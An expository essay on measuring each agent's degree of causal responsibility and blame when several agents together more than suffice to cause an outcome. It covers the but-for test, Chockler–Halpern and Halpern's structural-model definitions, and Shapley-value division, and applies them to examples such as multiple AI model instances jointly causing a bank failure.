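# Degrees of responsibility when many agents together do more than enough to cause an outcome

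## Why the usual causal test gives each agent nothing

A degree of responsibility is a number for how much one agent contributed to an outcome that several agents brought about together. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several such numbers, largely because the ordinary test of causation fails when more agents act than the outcome needed. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, give an example. Three people find an injured jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Lifting the trunk takes at least two people, but all three lift it and free the jogger. If any one of them had not helped, the other two would still have lifted the trunk, so by the ordinary test none of them caused the rescue.

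The usual test is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. It is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, and it is appealing because we usually care whether someone's act made a difference. In *Bostock*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the US Supreme Court described the procedure as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*). In the jogger case, the problem is changing only one thing at a time. The rescue would fail if two lifters were missing but succeed if only one were, so the test counts no lifter's act as a cause.

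The rescue is a case of overdetermination, meaning that more causes are present than the outcome needed, so removing any one would not prevent it. In the simplest form, the threshold case, n agents act and the outcome occurs if and only if at least q of them do. The surplus is n − q, the number of acting agents beyond the threshold. For the jogger, n is 3, q is 2 and the surplus is 1. Every agent passes the but-for test when the surplus is zero, and none does when it is 1 or more. If two people lift the trunk, each counts as a cause of the rescue under this test, but if a third joins in while the first two do exactly what they did before, none of the three does. As a group, the three still pass the test, since without them the jogger would have stayed under the trunk.

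Courts do not accept this verdict. In the textbook case two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, join and burn it down. Here n is 2 and q is 1, neither fire passes the but-for test, and judges have found it absurd to conclude that neither caused the loss. They impose liability in the jogger's structure too, where any two of three factors suffice for the harm. (Omissions are an exception. When several people each culpably fail to prevent the same harm, and each failure would have been enough, courts mostly hold none of them liable.)

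One way to save the but-for test is to describe the outcome in more detail. Under the commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal statutes, the court considers whether, without the act, the harm would have occurred exactly as it did, and three people presumably lift a trunk a little faster than two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a description detailed enough to remove every counterexample seems to make everything a cause of everything else. A rival test, whether the act was a "substantial factor" in the harm, avoids this problem mainly by leaving "substantial" vague. Both tests still give only a yes or a no, which is not enough for a court that wants to divide damages among the contributors.

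Philosophers ran into the same difficulty. Andreas and Guenther (2022) note that on David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual account, an event that overdetermines an effect is not a cause of it. Most later accounts rely on a hidden dependence, meaning that the effect would have depended on the event if the other overdetermining event had been absent.

All of this assumes that the agents act together. If one fire burns the house down before a second reaches it, only the first caused the loss. Elections don't clearly fit either case. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, contrast two philosophers' views. Richard Tuck holds that the votes that first added up to a majority caused the result. Alvin Goldman replies that our conventions often treat votes as simultaneous whatever order they arrive in. In a roll call in the US Congress, for example, no vote officially counts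 until every member has voted. The threshold case follows Goldman's view and puts all the agents on an equal footing.

### From three lifters to thousands of instances

When a large group causes harm, the but-for test can leave the victim without restitution. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered restitution for a victim whose abuse images circulated through a large, loosely connected network of people. The Court held that the but-for test was the wrong standard, because nobody could prove that her losses would have been smaller without any one possessor. The victim and the government argued instead for "aggregate causation", which covers conduct that is not enough to cause the harm alone but is more than enough in combination with the conduct of others. This is nearly a definition of the threshold case with a surplus. The U.S. Department of Justice argued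 in its brief that a victim should not go without restitution just because a thousand people harmed her rather than one. The Court accepted that such alternative tests may be necessary but called them a kind of legal fiction.

Copies of an AI model are a purer case of the problem, because the contributors can be exactly alike. An instance is one running copy of a model, acting on its own inputs, and the operator is the person or organisation that runs the instances. Once a model exists, an operator can start more instances without training it again, and their outputs need not be independent of one another, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes. Suppose n identical instances all take the same action, and harm follows if and only if at least q of them do. For example, each instance might manage one client's savings, and one morning they all withdraw the money from the same bank,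 which fails if at least q accounts are emptied at once. If n is larger than q, no single withdrawal made a difference to whether the bank failed.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how alike language models act by giving seven of them 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining deviations were correlated across models, more strongly for pairs of more capable models. Independent deviations would cancel out as more models joined, but the variance of the average could not fall below about half that of a single model, however many took part. In a simulated market, they then gave every trader the same commentary, which falsely claimed that the stock's displayed value was too high. When all the traders were language models, pricing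 errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

The first experiment used seven different models, so copies of a single model would presumably agree even more closely when their inputs are similar. Every order in the simulated market moves the price slightly, with no threshold to reach, so each trader makes some small difference. The bank is the harder case because it survives q − 1 withdrawals and fails at q.

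Some proposals for making AI safe also use but-for reasoning. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes penalising an AI for its impact, measured by comparing the world in which it runs with the world in which nobody ever turned it on. Under this proposal, one instance at the bank would incur hardly any penalty, because the two worlds are almost the same when the other instances are running, and the bank would still fail. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs may together have a large impact even if none of them does individually. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they describe as a patch for a particular issue.

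### A measure that scores zero

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) presents a numerical measure of causal responsibility for mobile robots and automated vehicles, called FeAR, that fails in the same way. FeAR compares what an agent did with what it was expected to do, for instance keep its speed and direction. The score is the proportion of another agent's collision-free options that the difference took away. A robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's collision-free options scores 0.3. An agent that by itself leaves another with no such options scores 1.

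George and colleagues then put a stationary agent between two others, both accelerating towards it from a standstill. The agent in the middle could not avoid a collision. Each of the other two scored 0, because if either had stayed where it was, the other would still have hit the agent in the middle. The trapped agent also rightly scored 0 for its own path, so no individual counted as responsible for the collision. Either of the two moving agents would have scored the maximum if it had acted alone.

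The researchers called this a caveat and pointed to measures for groups. A follow-up paper, *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026), supplies one by replacing the actions of several agents at once. In a simulation of a robot crossing a stream of pedestrians, one agent counted as restricting a certain pedestrian under the individual score, and four did under the group score. In randomised runs, such group effects were more common when the agents were close together. The agents were simple, moved on a grid and did not learn or adapt to each other, so the frequencies probably don't apply well to real streets. Still, the result suggests that overdetermination can arise in ordinary crossings without anyone contriving it. However, the group score does not determine how much of the responsibility belongs to each member.

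### Causal contribution and moral responsibility

An agent's causal contribution is the part its act played in bringing about the outcome. Moral responsibility also depends on what the agent intended, what it knew and whether it had a reasonable alternative. A bank clerk who empties an account on a convincingly forged instruction contributes to the bank's failure but may deserve no blame.

Brennan and Sayre-McCord imagine a woman who voted for Hitler in July 1932 and pleads that her single vote almost surely changed nothing. They reject this excuse, as will most readers. Goldman and Tuck would say that she was a cause after all, since her vote belonged, or probably belonged, to a set of votes that sufficed for the result. Brennan and Sayre-McCord think this misses the most important part, that she used her agency to support the outcome. If they are right, we can condemn her without any measure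 of causation.

A measure of causal contribution has other uses. Braham and van Hees point out that many people want punishment and reward to be at least in line with what a person contributed, and that institutions have to distribute responsibility somehow. For AI instances, one can work out how much an instance contributed without deciding whether a model intends or knows anything, and then argue separately about whether the blame belongs to the operator, the developer or someone else. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) also separates these steps, addressing the amount of causal contribution first and who bears responsibility second. A causal measure by itself does not settle whether anyone is answerable when many people contribute, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

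The names of the measures can be misleading. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern called the best-known one a degree of responsibility, but as Braham and van Hees observe, it is effectively based on causal contribution alone.

### Five questions for any measure

A measure of responsibility should give every contributor a number above zero and every bystander zero. Braham and van Hees add to their story a child who picks up twigs while the others lift. The but-for test correctly gives the child zero, but it also gives zero to the lifters. Counting everyone who was present makes too many agents responsible, which George and colleagues, borrowing a term, call a responsibility glut. At the bank, an instance that was running but left its client's money alone should get zero.

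If two people are enough to lift something, it seems reasonable that each of thirty lifters should be less responsible than each of three, because the thirty have a larger surplus and are much further from needing any one of them. The but-for test's result changes when a third lifter joins, but not when another twenty-seven do. It is less obvious whether only the surplus should count. Three agents where two would do and a thousand where 999 would do both have a surplus of 1, and we may or may not want to assign the same degree of responsibility to an agent in each group.

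A third question is whether the amounts add up to a fixed total. They should when they are used to divide a sum of money, but other measures have a different purpose. *AUDITA* (2026) presents a method for auditing groups of AI agents. It assigns degrees of responsibility that need not sum to one, and the paper warns against reading them as shares. Brennan and Sayre-McCord use an example to show how much the choice matters. Seven coast guards are on call when two distress calls come in, one from a ship with 140 people and one from a boat with a single person. The large rescue boat needs a crew of six and the small one a crew of one, so six should go to the ship and one to the boat. Suppose all seven go to the ship. If each member of a sufficient crew can claim full credit, up to seven people can claim 140 lives each. If they divide the credit equally, each gets 20. Even 20 is far more than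 the one life the seventh guard could have saved by taking the small boat, though that guard added nothing on the large one. Either kind of credit may fairly record who took part, but it is a poor guide to where the seventh guard should go.

If a measure divides responsibility equally among instances, an operator's share depends on how many instances it runs. Contributors seldom split into several when they are people, but software makes this easy, since an operator can give nine accounts to one instance or one account to each of nine. Suppose two operators run one instance each and both contribute to a harm. Each has half the responsibility. If the first then spreads the same work over nine instances, its share rises to nine tenths and the other operator's falls to one tenth, although only the number of processes has changed. Under a different rule, splitting might reduce an operator's share,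 which is worse because operators would then have a reason to split.

Degrees of responsibility can also be hard to compute. A method that examines every group that can be formed from k agents has 2^k groups to consider, as George and colleagues note for one such method. That is 256 groups for the eight agents in their simulations and over a billion for thirty. If the agents are identical, there are far fewer cases to check, because groups of the same size are interchangeable. Finding the threshold may be harder than the arithmetic. Braham and van Hees assume that we know how many people it takes to lift the trunk, but after a bank failure people may disagree about how many withdrawals the bank would have survived. A measure that depends on the surplus can be no more accurate than the estimate of the threshold q.

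## The Chockler–Halpern degree of responsibility and degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election between Mr. B and Mr. G. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters passes the but-for test, but if he wins 11–0, none of his eleven voters does. They therefore measure how far the actual vote was from one in which a given voter would have been critical, meaning that the result would have changed if that voter alone had switched sides. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that voter critical. At 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch to Mr. G to make the vote 6–5, so each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

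The counting is easy here because the relevant changes are obvious. They are less obvious in other cases, and if we could imagine any change we liked, far too many events would count as causes. Chockler and Halpern took their rules for hypothetical changes from a definition of causation, based on structural models, that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl, another computer scientist.

### Structural models

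A structural model is a set of variables with equations that define how each depends on the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire with three variables. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, D is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either the lightning or the match is enough to start the fire, the equation is F = max(L, D). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, D).

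The equations run in only one direction, like assignments in a computer program. Setting L to 1 makes F equal to 1, but if a volcano sets the forest on fire, F becomes 1 and L doesn't change. To work out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for D with D = 0, keeps the other equations and solves again. This replacement is called an intervention.

Defining causes with a model that already contains causal information may look circular. Halpern replies that the equations express only what interventions would do, and that in most examples people agree on the appropriate model. Where they disagree, he thinks it an advantage that the definition makes the dispute about which model describes the world better.

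Some variables, called exogenous, have values set by factors outside the model. An example is whatever made the arsonist decide to drop the match. The other variables are endogenous, and only these can be causes or effects. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. Chockler and Halpern consider only models without feedback loops, in which each context leads to exactly one solution.

In the threshold case, each agent has a variable that equals 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome has a variable that equals 1 if and only if at least q agents act.

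### When an act counts as a cause

Take a model M, a context u, an act X = x and an outcome φ. In the version that Chockler and Halpern used, the act is a cause of the outcome if three conditions hold:

- AC1: The act and the outcome both happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ, where ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context.
- AC2: One can divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find another value x′ for X and values w′ for W, such that (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ, and (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z\*]φ for every selection Z′ of the variables in Z other than X, where z\* stands for their actual values.
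- AC3: The cause is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

The square brackets stand for interventions. AC2(a) applies the but-for test under a contingency, a hypothetical setting of the other variables. It requires that if the variables in W had the values w′ and the act had not occurred, the outcome would not have occurred either. AC2(b) requires that under the same contingency the outcome does occur if the act does, even if any of the remaining variables are reset to their actual values. This ensures that the outcome's absence in AC2(a) is due to the absence of the act, not to the contingency alone. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together be a cause of the fire whenever dropping a match was.

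Suppose lightning struck, the arsonist dropped the match, and either alone was enough to start the fire. The match fails the but-for test, but it is a cause under AC2 if W consists of L, set to 0, because without lightning there is a fire if the match drops and none if it doesn't. The lightning is also a cause, by the same argument with the roles exchanged.

### The degree of responsibility

An act that is not a cause has degree of responsibility 0. For a cause, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must change from their actual values for a contingency to satisfy AC2. W can also include variables held at their actual values, but these do not count toward k.

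In the threshold case, an acting agent is critical when exactly q agents act, including that one. If n agents act, it becomes critical only if n − q of the others do not act. Fewer changes are not enough, because each change removes at most one agent from the count. So k is the surplus, n − q, and every acting agent has degree 1/(n − q + 1). An agent that did not act has degree 0, because its acting could never have prevented the outcome.

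| Case | Acting (n) | Needed (q) | Surplus | Degree of each | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 6–5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Vote of 11–0 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| Vote of 1001–0 | 1001 | 501 | 500 | 1/501 | 2.00 |
| Two fires, either enough | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three lifters, two needed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Thirty lifters, two needed | 30 | 2 | 28 | 1/29 | 1.03 |
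| A thousand lifters, 999 needed | 1000 | 999 | 1 | 1/2 | 500 |

The degrees add up to n/(n − q + 1), which equals 1 only if a single agent is enough for the outcome. They are therefore not shares of a fixed whole, as Braham and van Hees also note. The six voters who win 6–5 together have about three times as much responsibility as the eleven who win 11–0, though the outcome is the same. The degrees would need to be rescaled before being used to divide a bill.

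An agent's degree of responsibility depends only on the surplus, so each of a thousand lifters where 999 are needed is as responsible as each of three where two are needed. This is easier to accept because, in a threshold case, the reciprocal of the degree is the size of the smallest group, including the agent, that could have prevented the outcome by acting differently together. That group has six members in the 11–0 vote and two in either lifting case.

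Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, since a component with degree 1 can make the system fail on its own. If a program must eventually reach some condition and does so in three of its states, each of those states has degree 1/3, and the program still meets the requirement if any two of them fail.

They also concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A man who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election and one of the hundred winners at 100–99 both have degree 1, though the second may feel that he shares the responsibility with 99 others. The definition has no room for this feeling. (Halpern was already working on an alternative that used the Shapley value, a way of dividing a group's total among its members, to tell the two apart.)

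American tort law also often assigns liability differently from what the degree of responsibility suggests. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at Ned's $100 bottle, the rocks hit simultaneously, and either is enough to break it. Each thrower has degree of responsibility 1/2, which suggests that each should pay $50. But under joint and several liability, Ned can recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy can't pay. If it takes two rocks to break the bottle, each thrower has degree 1, and the degrees don't suggest how to divide the cost.

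### How the degree depends on the model

The example is harder when the rocks don't arrive together. Suzy and Billy both throw accurately, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Almost everyone would say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not. A simple model has three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = 1 if either throws. Suzy and Billy have symmetric roles in this model. Each child's throw becomes critical after one change, which is that the other child doesn't throw, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

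Chockler and Halpern therefore refine the model with two more variables, SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle). The equations are now:

- SH = 1 if ST = 1
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0
- BS = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1

In this model Billy's throw is no longer a cause. The natural contingency to consider is that Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters if and only if Billy throws, as AC2(a) requires. But AC2(b) also requires that the bottle still shatter in this contingency when Billy throws and BH has its actual value. That value is 0, because Billy's rock did not actually hit, so the bottle stays whole. AC2(b) therefore fails, and Billy's degree of responsibility is 0.

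Suzy's degree rises from 1/2 to 1. Let W contain BT and BH, both held at their actual values, so Billy throws and doesn't hit. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't. No variable in W has changed, so k is 0. This contingency is strange, because Billy's accurate throw would have hit if Suzy hadn't thrown. One can rule out such settings by specifying in advance which combinations of values are allowed. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw only in the contingency where Billy doesn't throw, which changes one variable, so her degree is 1/2 again.

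The same story can thus give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2, then 1, then 1/2 again. The first change is legitimate, since the simple model leaves out who hit first. The step from 1 back to 1/2 is harder to justify, because it depends on which imaginary situations are judged reasonable, and people who agree on every fact of the case could judge this differently.

The degree of responsibility depends on how finely one divides the variables, even when nobody disputes the facts or the contingencies. Chockler and Halpern return to the 11–0 vote and describe it with one variable for the first voter and one for the other ten together. A single change to the combined variable now makes the first voter critical, so that voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The same question arises for AI instances that follow a shared policy, which one could represent as one variable or as thousands.

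To deal with this, Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each variable a weight. The degree of responsibility is then the weight of the act divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight that has to change. The obvious weight for a variable standing for ten voters is 10, but that gives a degree of 1/11. To recover 1/6, the weight has to be 5, the number of those voters who would have to switch, so one has to solve the original problem before choosing the weight.

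Their other example for weights also needs a correction. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Chockler and Halpern give both a degree of 1/2, but under their definition it should be 1, since the porch would have held without either load. Weights make no difference here, because no other variable has to change. They would matter if the porch could bear only 99 pounds, because either load alone would then collapse it. The unweighted degrees would be 1/2 each, and weighting by pounds would change them to 9/10 and 1/10.

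### Halpern's modified definition

The 2004 definition also gives responsibility to some people who seem to deserve none. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a prisoner who dies if either A loads B's gun and B shoots, or C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The definition counts A's loading as a cause because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. That contingency requires two changes, so the Chockler–Halpern rule gives A a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the death, even though nobody fired the gun A loaded.

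In a second example, candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2. If a third candidate, C, is on the ballot but gets no votes, B's two voters become causes of A's victory. Had eight of A's voters chosen C, the vote would have been 9–2–8, and one of B's voters could then have produced a tie by moving to C. The 2004 rule therefore gives each of B's voters a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for the victory of the candidate they opposed, only slightly less than the 1/8 it gives each of A's voters.

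Halpern and Pearl had tightened AC2(b) in 2005 to handle the loaded-gun example, but this did not fix the election example. In his 2015 version, Halpern changes AC2(a) instead, so that the contingency may only hold other variables at their actual values. AC2(b) then follows automatically and is no longer needed. Under this version, neither loading the unfired gun nor voting for B is a cause.

Under the modified definition, a cause may have to consist of several acts. When either the lightning or the match would have been enough to start the fire, neither is a cause by itself. Each is part of a cause, the conjunction of the two, because both would have to change to prevent the fire. In an 11–0 vote, any six votes together form a cause. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in this sense.

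The contingency no longer contains changes to count, so the degree of responsibility needs a new rule, which Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) give in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*. If an act is part of a cause, its degree is 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the joint cause, including the act itself, plus the number of variables that the contingency holds fixed. The rule uses the cause and contingency that make k smallest. In the threshold case, the smallest joint cause has n − q + 1 members and nothing needs to be held fixed, so the degree is 1/(n − q + 1), as before.

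The two rules give different results when the contingency must hold a variable fixed. In the refined model of the rocks, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself if we hold BH at 0. The original rule does not count BH, so it gives her a degree of responsibility of 1. The modified rule counts both her throw and BH, so it gives her 1/2, without anyone having to decide which contingencies are reasonable.

The modified rule is also less sensitive to added detail. Halpern considers a fire that either lightning or a match could start, and adds variables that record whether it started through the lightning alone, the match alone or both. Holding "the match alone" at its actual value of 0 makes the fire depend on the lightning, which therefore becomes a full cause. The lightning's degree of responsibility is still 1/2 under the modified rule, but under the original rule the added variables alone would raise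 both its degree and the match's to 1.

Both versions sometimes count a bystander as a contributor. Suppose that an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison the victim's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts in an antidote. The victim survives. Either the lack of poison or the antidote would have been enough for survival, so the equation has the same form as for the two fires, and the bodyguard's degree of responsibility is 1/2 under both rules. Most people would say that the antidote did nothing. Halpern deals with this by ranking situations by how normal they are and disregarding contingencies less normal than what actually happened, such as the one in which the assassin poisons the coffee. Someone has to add this ranking to the model.

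Unequal contributions are another difficulty. In Halpern's last example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are but-for causes, each with degree of responsibility 1. If it takes 50, the two form a joint cause and have degree 1/2 each. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the modified definition, because A's 100 kilograms would have been enough whatever B did. Under the earlier definitions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 40 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100. It is odd that B's responsibility depends on A's options. The law would typically count B as a contributor, and Halpern suggests the degree of blame may serve better here than causation.

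### How hard it is to compute

Finding a degree of responsibility requires searching for the smallest contingency, and the number of possible contingencies grows exponentially with the number of variables. A problem is in NP if one can quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take an exhaustive search. In the next class up, Σ₂ᴾ, even the check may require going through exponentially many cases. Deciding whether an act is a cause under the original definition is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ if variables can take more than two values, and as hard as any problem in NP if the model is binary.

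Chockler and Halpern show that computing the degree adds little to this. Given an oracle that could tell whether the degree is at least a given value, one could find the exact degree by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. This takes about log n questions for n variables, or about ten for a thousand variables. The problem is complete for FP^(Σ₂ᴾ[log n]) in general models and for FP^(NP[log n]) in binary ones. Computing blame requires answers for every situation the agent considers possible, but one can ask about all of them in parallel.

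The modified definition makes it easier to check whether a given set of acts is a cause, but Alechina and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act is part of some cause is still Σ₂ᴾ-complete. They also study monotone models, which are binary models whose equations contain no negations, so switching a variable on never switches another off. In these models, finding a cause takes polynomial time, but deciding whether an act's degree of responsibility is at least 1/k is NP-complete. If the equations are also conjunctive, computing the degree takes polynomial time. In a team's plan, conjunctive equations mean that every step requires all of its preconditions and each precondition can be met in only one way.

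Responsibility is easy to compute in a threshold case with a surplus because the agents are interchangeable, so only the number removed matters, and the formula gives that number directly. These results alone would not make it easy, since the case is monotone but not conjunctive. If the agents' contributions differ, the number removed is no longer enough. To make a voter with one vote critical among voters with various numbers of votes, one has to find others whose votes add up to exactly one less than the threshold. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

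### Agents who act more than once

Alechina and colleagues extend the measure from agents with one variable each to agents in charge of several tasks. If an agent controls m of the variables in a joint cause, and k is the size of the cause plus the number of variables held fixed, the agent's degree is the largest value of m/k over all causes and contingencies. In their example, one contractor on a road project has to lay cables, another has to do the preparatory work and the surfacing, and neither does anything. If the first contractor was willing but could not start, the second is fully responsible. If the first was unwilling too, the cause has three parts, and the first contractor has degree 1/3 and the second 2/3.

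In the threshold case, this rule gives an agent who controls r of the n acting variables a degree of r/(n − q + 1), capped at 1. A party boss who controls three of the eleven votes at 11–0 has degree 1/2, and one who controls six has degree 1, because six votes are enough to reverse the result. An operator with many instances is in a similar position.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study agents who act repeatedly and respond to what they observe. They imagine an assassin who has two opportunities to poison a victim's water, poisons it at the first, and would have poisoned it at the second if it had still been clean. The death depends on the first act only if the second is held at "don't poison". The cause and the contingency therefore contain one variable each,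 and the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who did the same thing with no backup plan would have degree 1, so this measure makes the more determined killer less responsible.

To remove this advantage, Triantafyllou and colleagues subtract the number of the agent's own variables in the contingency from k, which gives both assassins degree 1. They also define the degree of responsibility as a weighted average of m/k over all pairs of a cause and a contingency, instead of using only the cause that gives the agent the highest score. The average includes pairs in which the agent plays no part and m is 0, and different weights give different measures.

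Averaging makes a large difference in the threshold case. At 11–0, there are 462 sets of six voters who could have reversed the result together, and each voter belongs to 252 of them. With equal weights, the average is (252/462) × 1/6, or 1/11. In general it is 1/n, where n is the number of voters on the winning side. The degrees then add up to one, but for a given n they no longer depend on the surplus. The degree for each winning voter at 6–5, who was critical, falls from 1 to 1/6.

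Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of a cause. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because with the assassin's choice fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Their definition avoids this result by requiring the cause and the contingency together to be minimal. It also counts an act as part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information in the imagined situation. In 250 simulated multi-round card games between two teams of two, correcting causes that broke these requirements changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the measure. These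 changes make no difference when agents each act once, simultaneously and without seeing one another, but they would matter if each withdrawal at the bank made the next one more likely.

### The degree of blame

So far we have assumed that we know what happened and how the world works, but the agent usually did not. A doctor may be fully responsible, in the causal sense, for the death of a patient who reacted badly to a drug, without having known that the drug was dangerous. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second quantity, the degree of blame, as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting.

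They represent these beliefs as a set K of situations, each consisting of a model and a context, with a probability for each. The agent may be unsure about the facts (does this patient have high blood pressure?) or about the equations (what does this drug do?). To calculate the blame for setting X to x, one supposes in each situation that the agent acts, finds the degree of responsibility, multiplies it by the probability of the situation and adds up the results:

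db(K, Pr, X ← x, φ) = Σ dr((M with X ← x, u), X = x, φ) · Pr(M, u)

A firing squad of ten excellent marksmen illustrates the difference between responsibility and blame. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. A marksman could even have responsibility 1 and blame 0 if he was wrongly certain that his rifle held blanks.

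In the second example, Suzy is about to throw her rock and considers four situations equally likely. In the first, Billy has already broken the bottle, so her degree of responsibility would be 0. In the second, the two rocks hit together, and it would be 1/2. In the third, her rock hits first, and in the fourth, Billy doesn't throw, so it would be 1 in both. Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. If the model rules out the possibility that Billy's accurate throw misses, the third value and her degree of blame both drop to 1/2, so blame also depends on how the situation is modelled.

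Suppose an outcome occurs when at least q agents act. To find the degree of blame of an agent who acts, take each possible number j of other agents from q − 1 upward, divide the probability that exactly j of them act by j − q + 2, and add the results. For example, if the threshold is 3 and each of five other agents acts independently with probability 1/2, the agent's degree of blame is about 0.53.

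| Others who act | Probability | Degree of responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 6/32 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10/32 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 10/32 | 1/2 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 5/32 | 1/3 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 0.008 |

The degree of blame is about 0.53. The chance that the agent is critical is only 0.31, which is the second row alone. Blame is never lower than this chance, because it includes the same term and adds something for every case in which the agent acts and more agents act than the threshold requires. If the group grows while the threshold stays at 3, blame falls much more slowly than the chance of being critical. With twenty others instead of five, that chance falls to about 1 in 5,500, while the degree of blame is still 0.12.

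The degree of blame can also reflect uncertainty about the threshold. Suppose six agents are certain to act and each thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 3 or 5. Each agent's degree of responsibility would be 1/4 if the threshold is 3 and 1/2 if it is 5, so the degree of blame is the average, 3/8. One can therefore calculate blame when nobody knows exactly how many withdrawals a bank would survive, as long as one can assign a probability to each possible threshold.

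It is less clear whose probabilities these should be. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what she actually believed. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that she should have checked the patient's blood pressure, and her blame is high relative to the beliefs she would then have had. The choice also matters when there is a surplus. If we use actual beliefs, an agent who is convinced that everyone else will act has a low degree of blame, even if the conviction is unfounded, so careless people can lower their blame by assuming that the crowd is large. Using the beliefs that the agent ought to have had prevents this, but the definition gives no guidance on what those are.

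Chockler and Halpern mention a third possibility, using what people know after the event. Suppose that spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and that a cold costs him $300. Beforehand, the expected cost of spraying is $30. Once he has a cold, he cannot be among the 70% who would have stayed well despite the spraying, so the chance that the spraying made the difference is one in three, which suggests damages of $100. In the threshold case above, learning that the outcome occurred rules out the first row of the table and raises the agent's expected degree of responsibility from 0.53 to 0.65. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

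## Dividing a group's responsibility with the Shapley value

The Chockler–Halpern degree starts from a single agent's act. Another approach is to decide first how much the whole group is responsible for and then divide that amount among its members. The first step is easy in the jogger's case because the three lifters pass the but-for test as a group. Their total responsibility is 1, which must then be divided among them.

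The best-known rule for such divisions is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. Each member receives the amount by which the group's total rises when they join, averaged over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time. In the jogger's case, the first lifter achieves nothing, the second completes the rescue and the third adds nothing. Each of the three comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

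### The formula and its axioms

Let N be the set of n members, and let v(S) be the amount that a subset S brings about by itself, with v(∅) = 0. Member i's Shapley value is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The first is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

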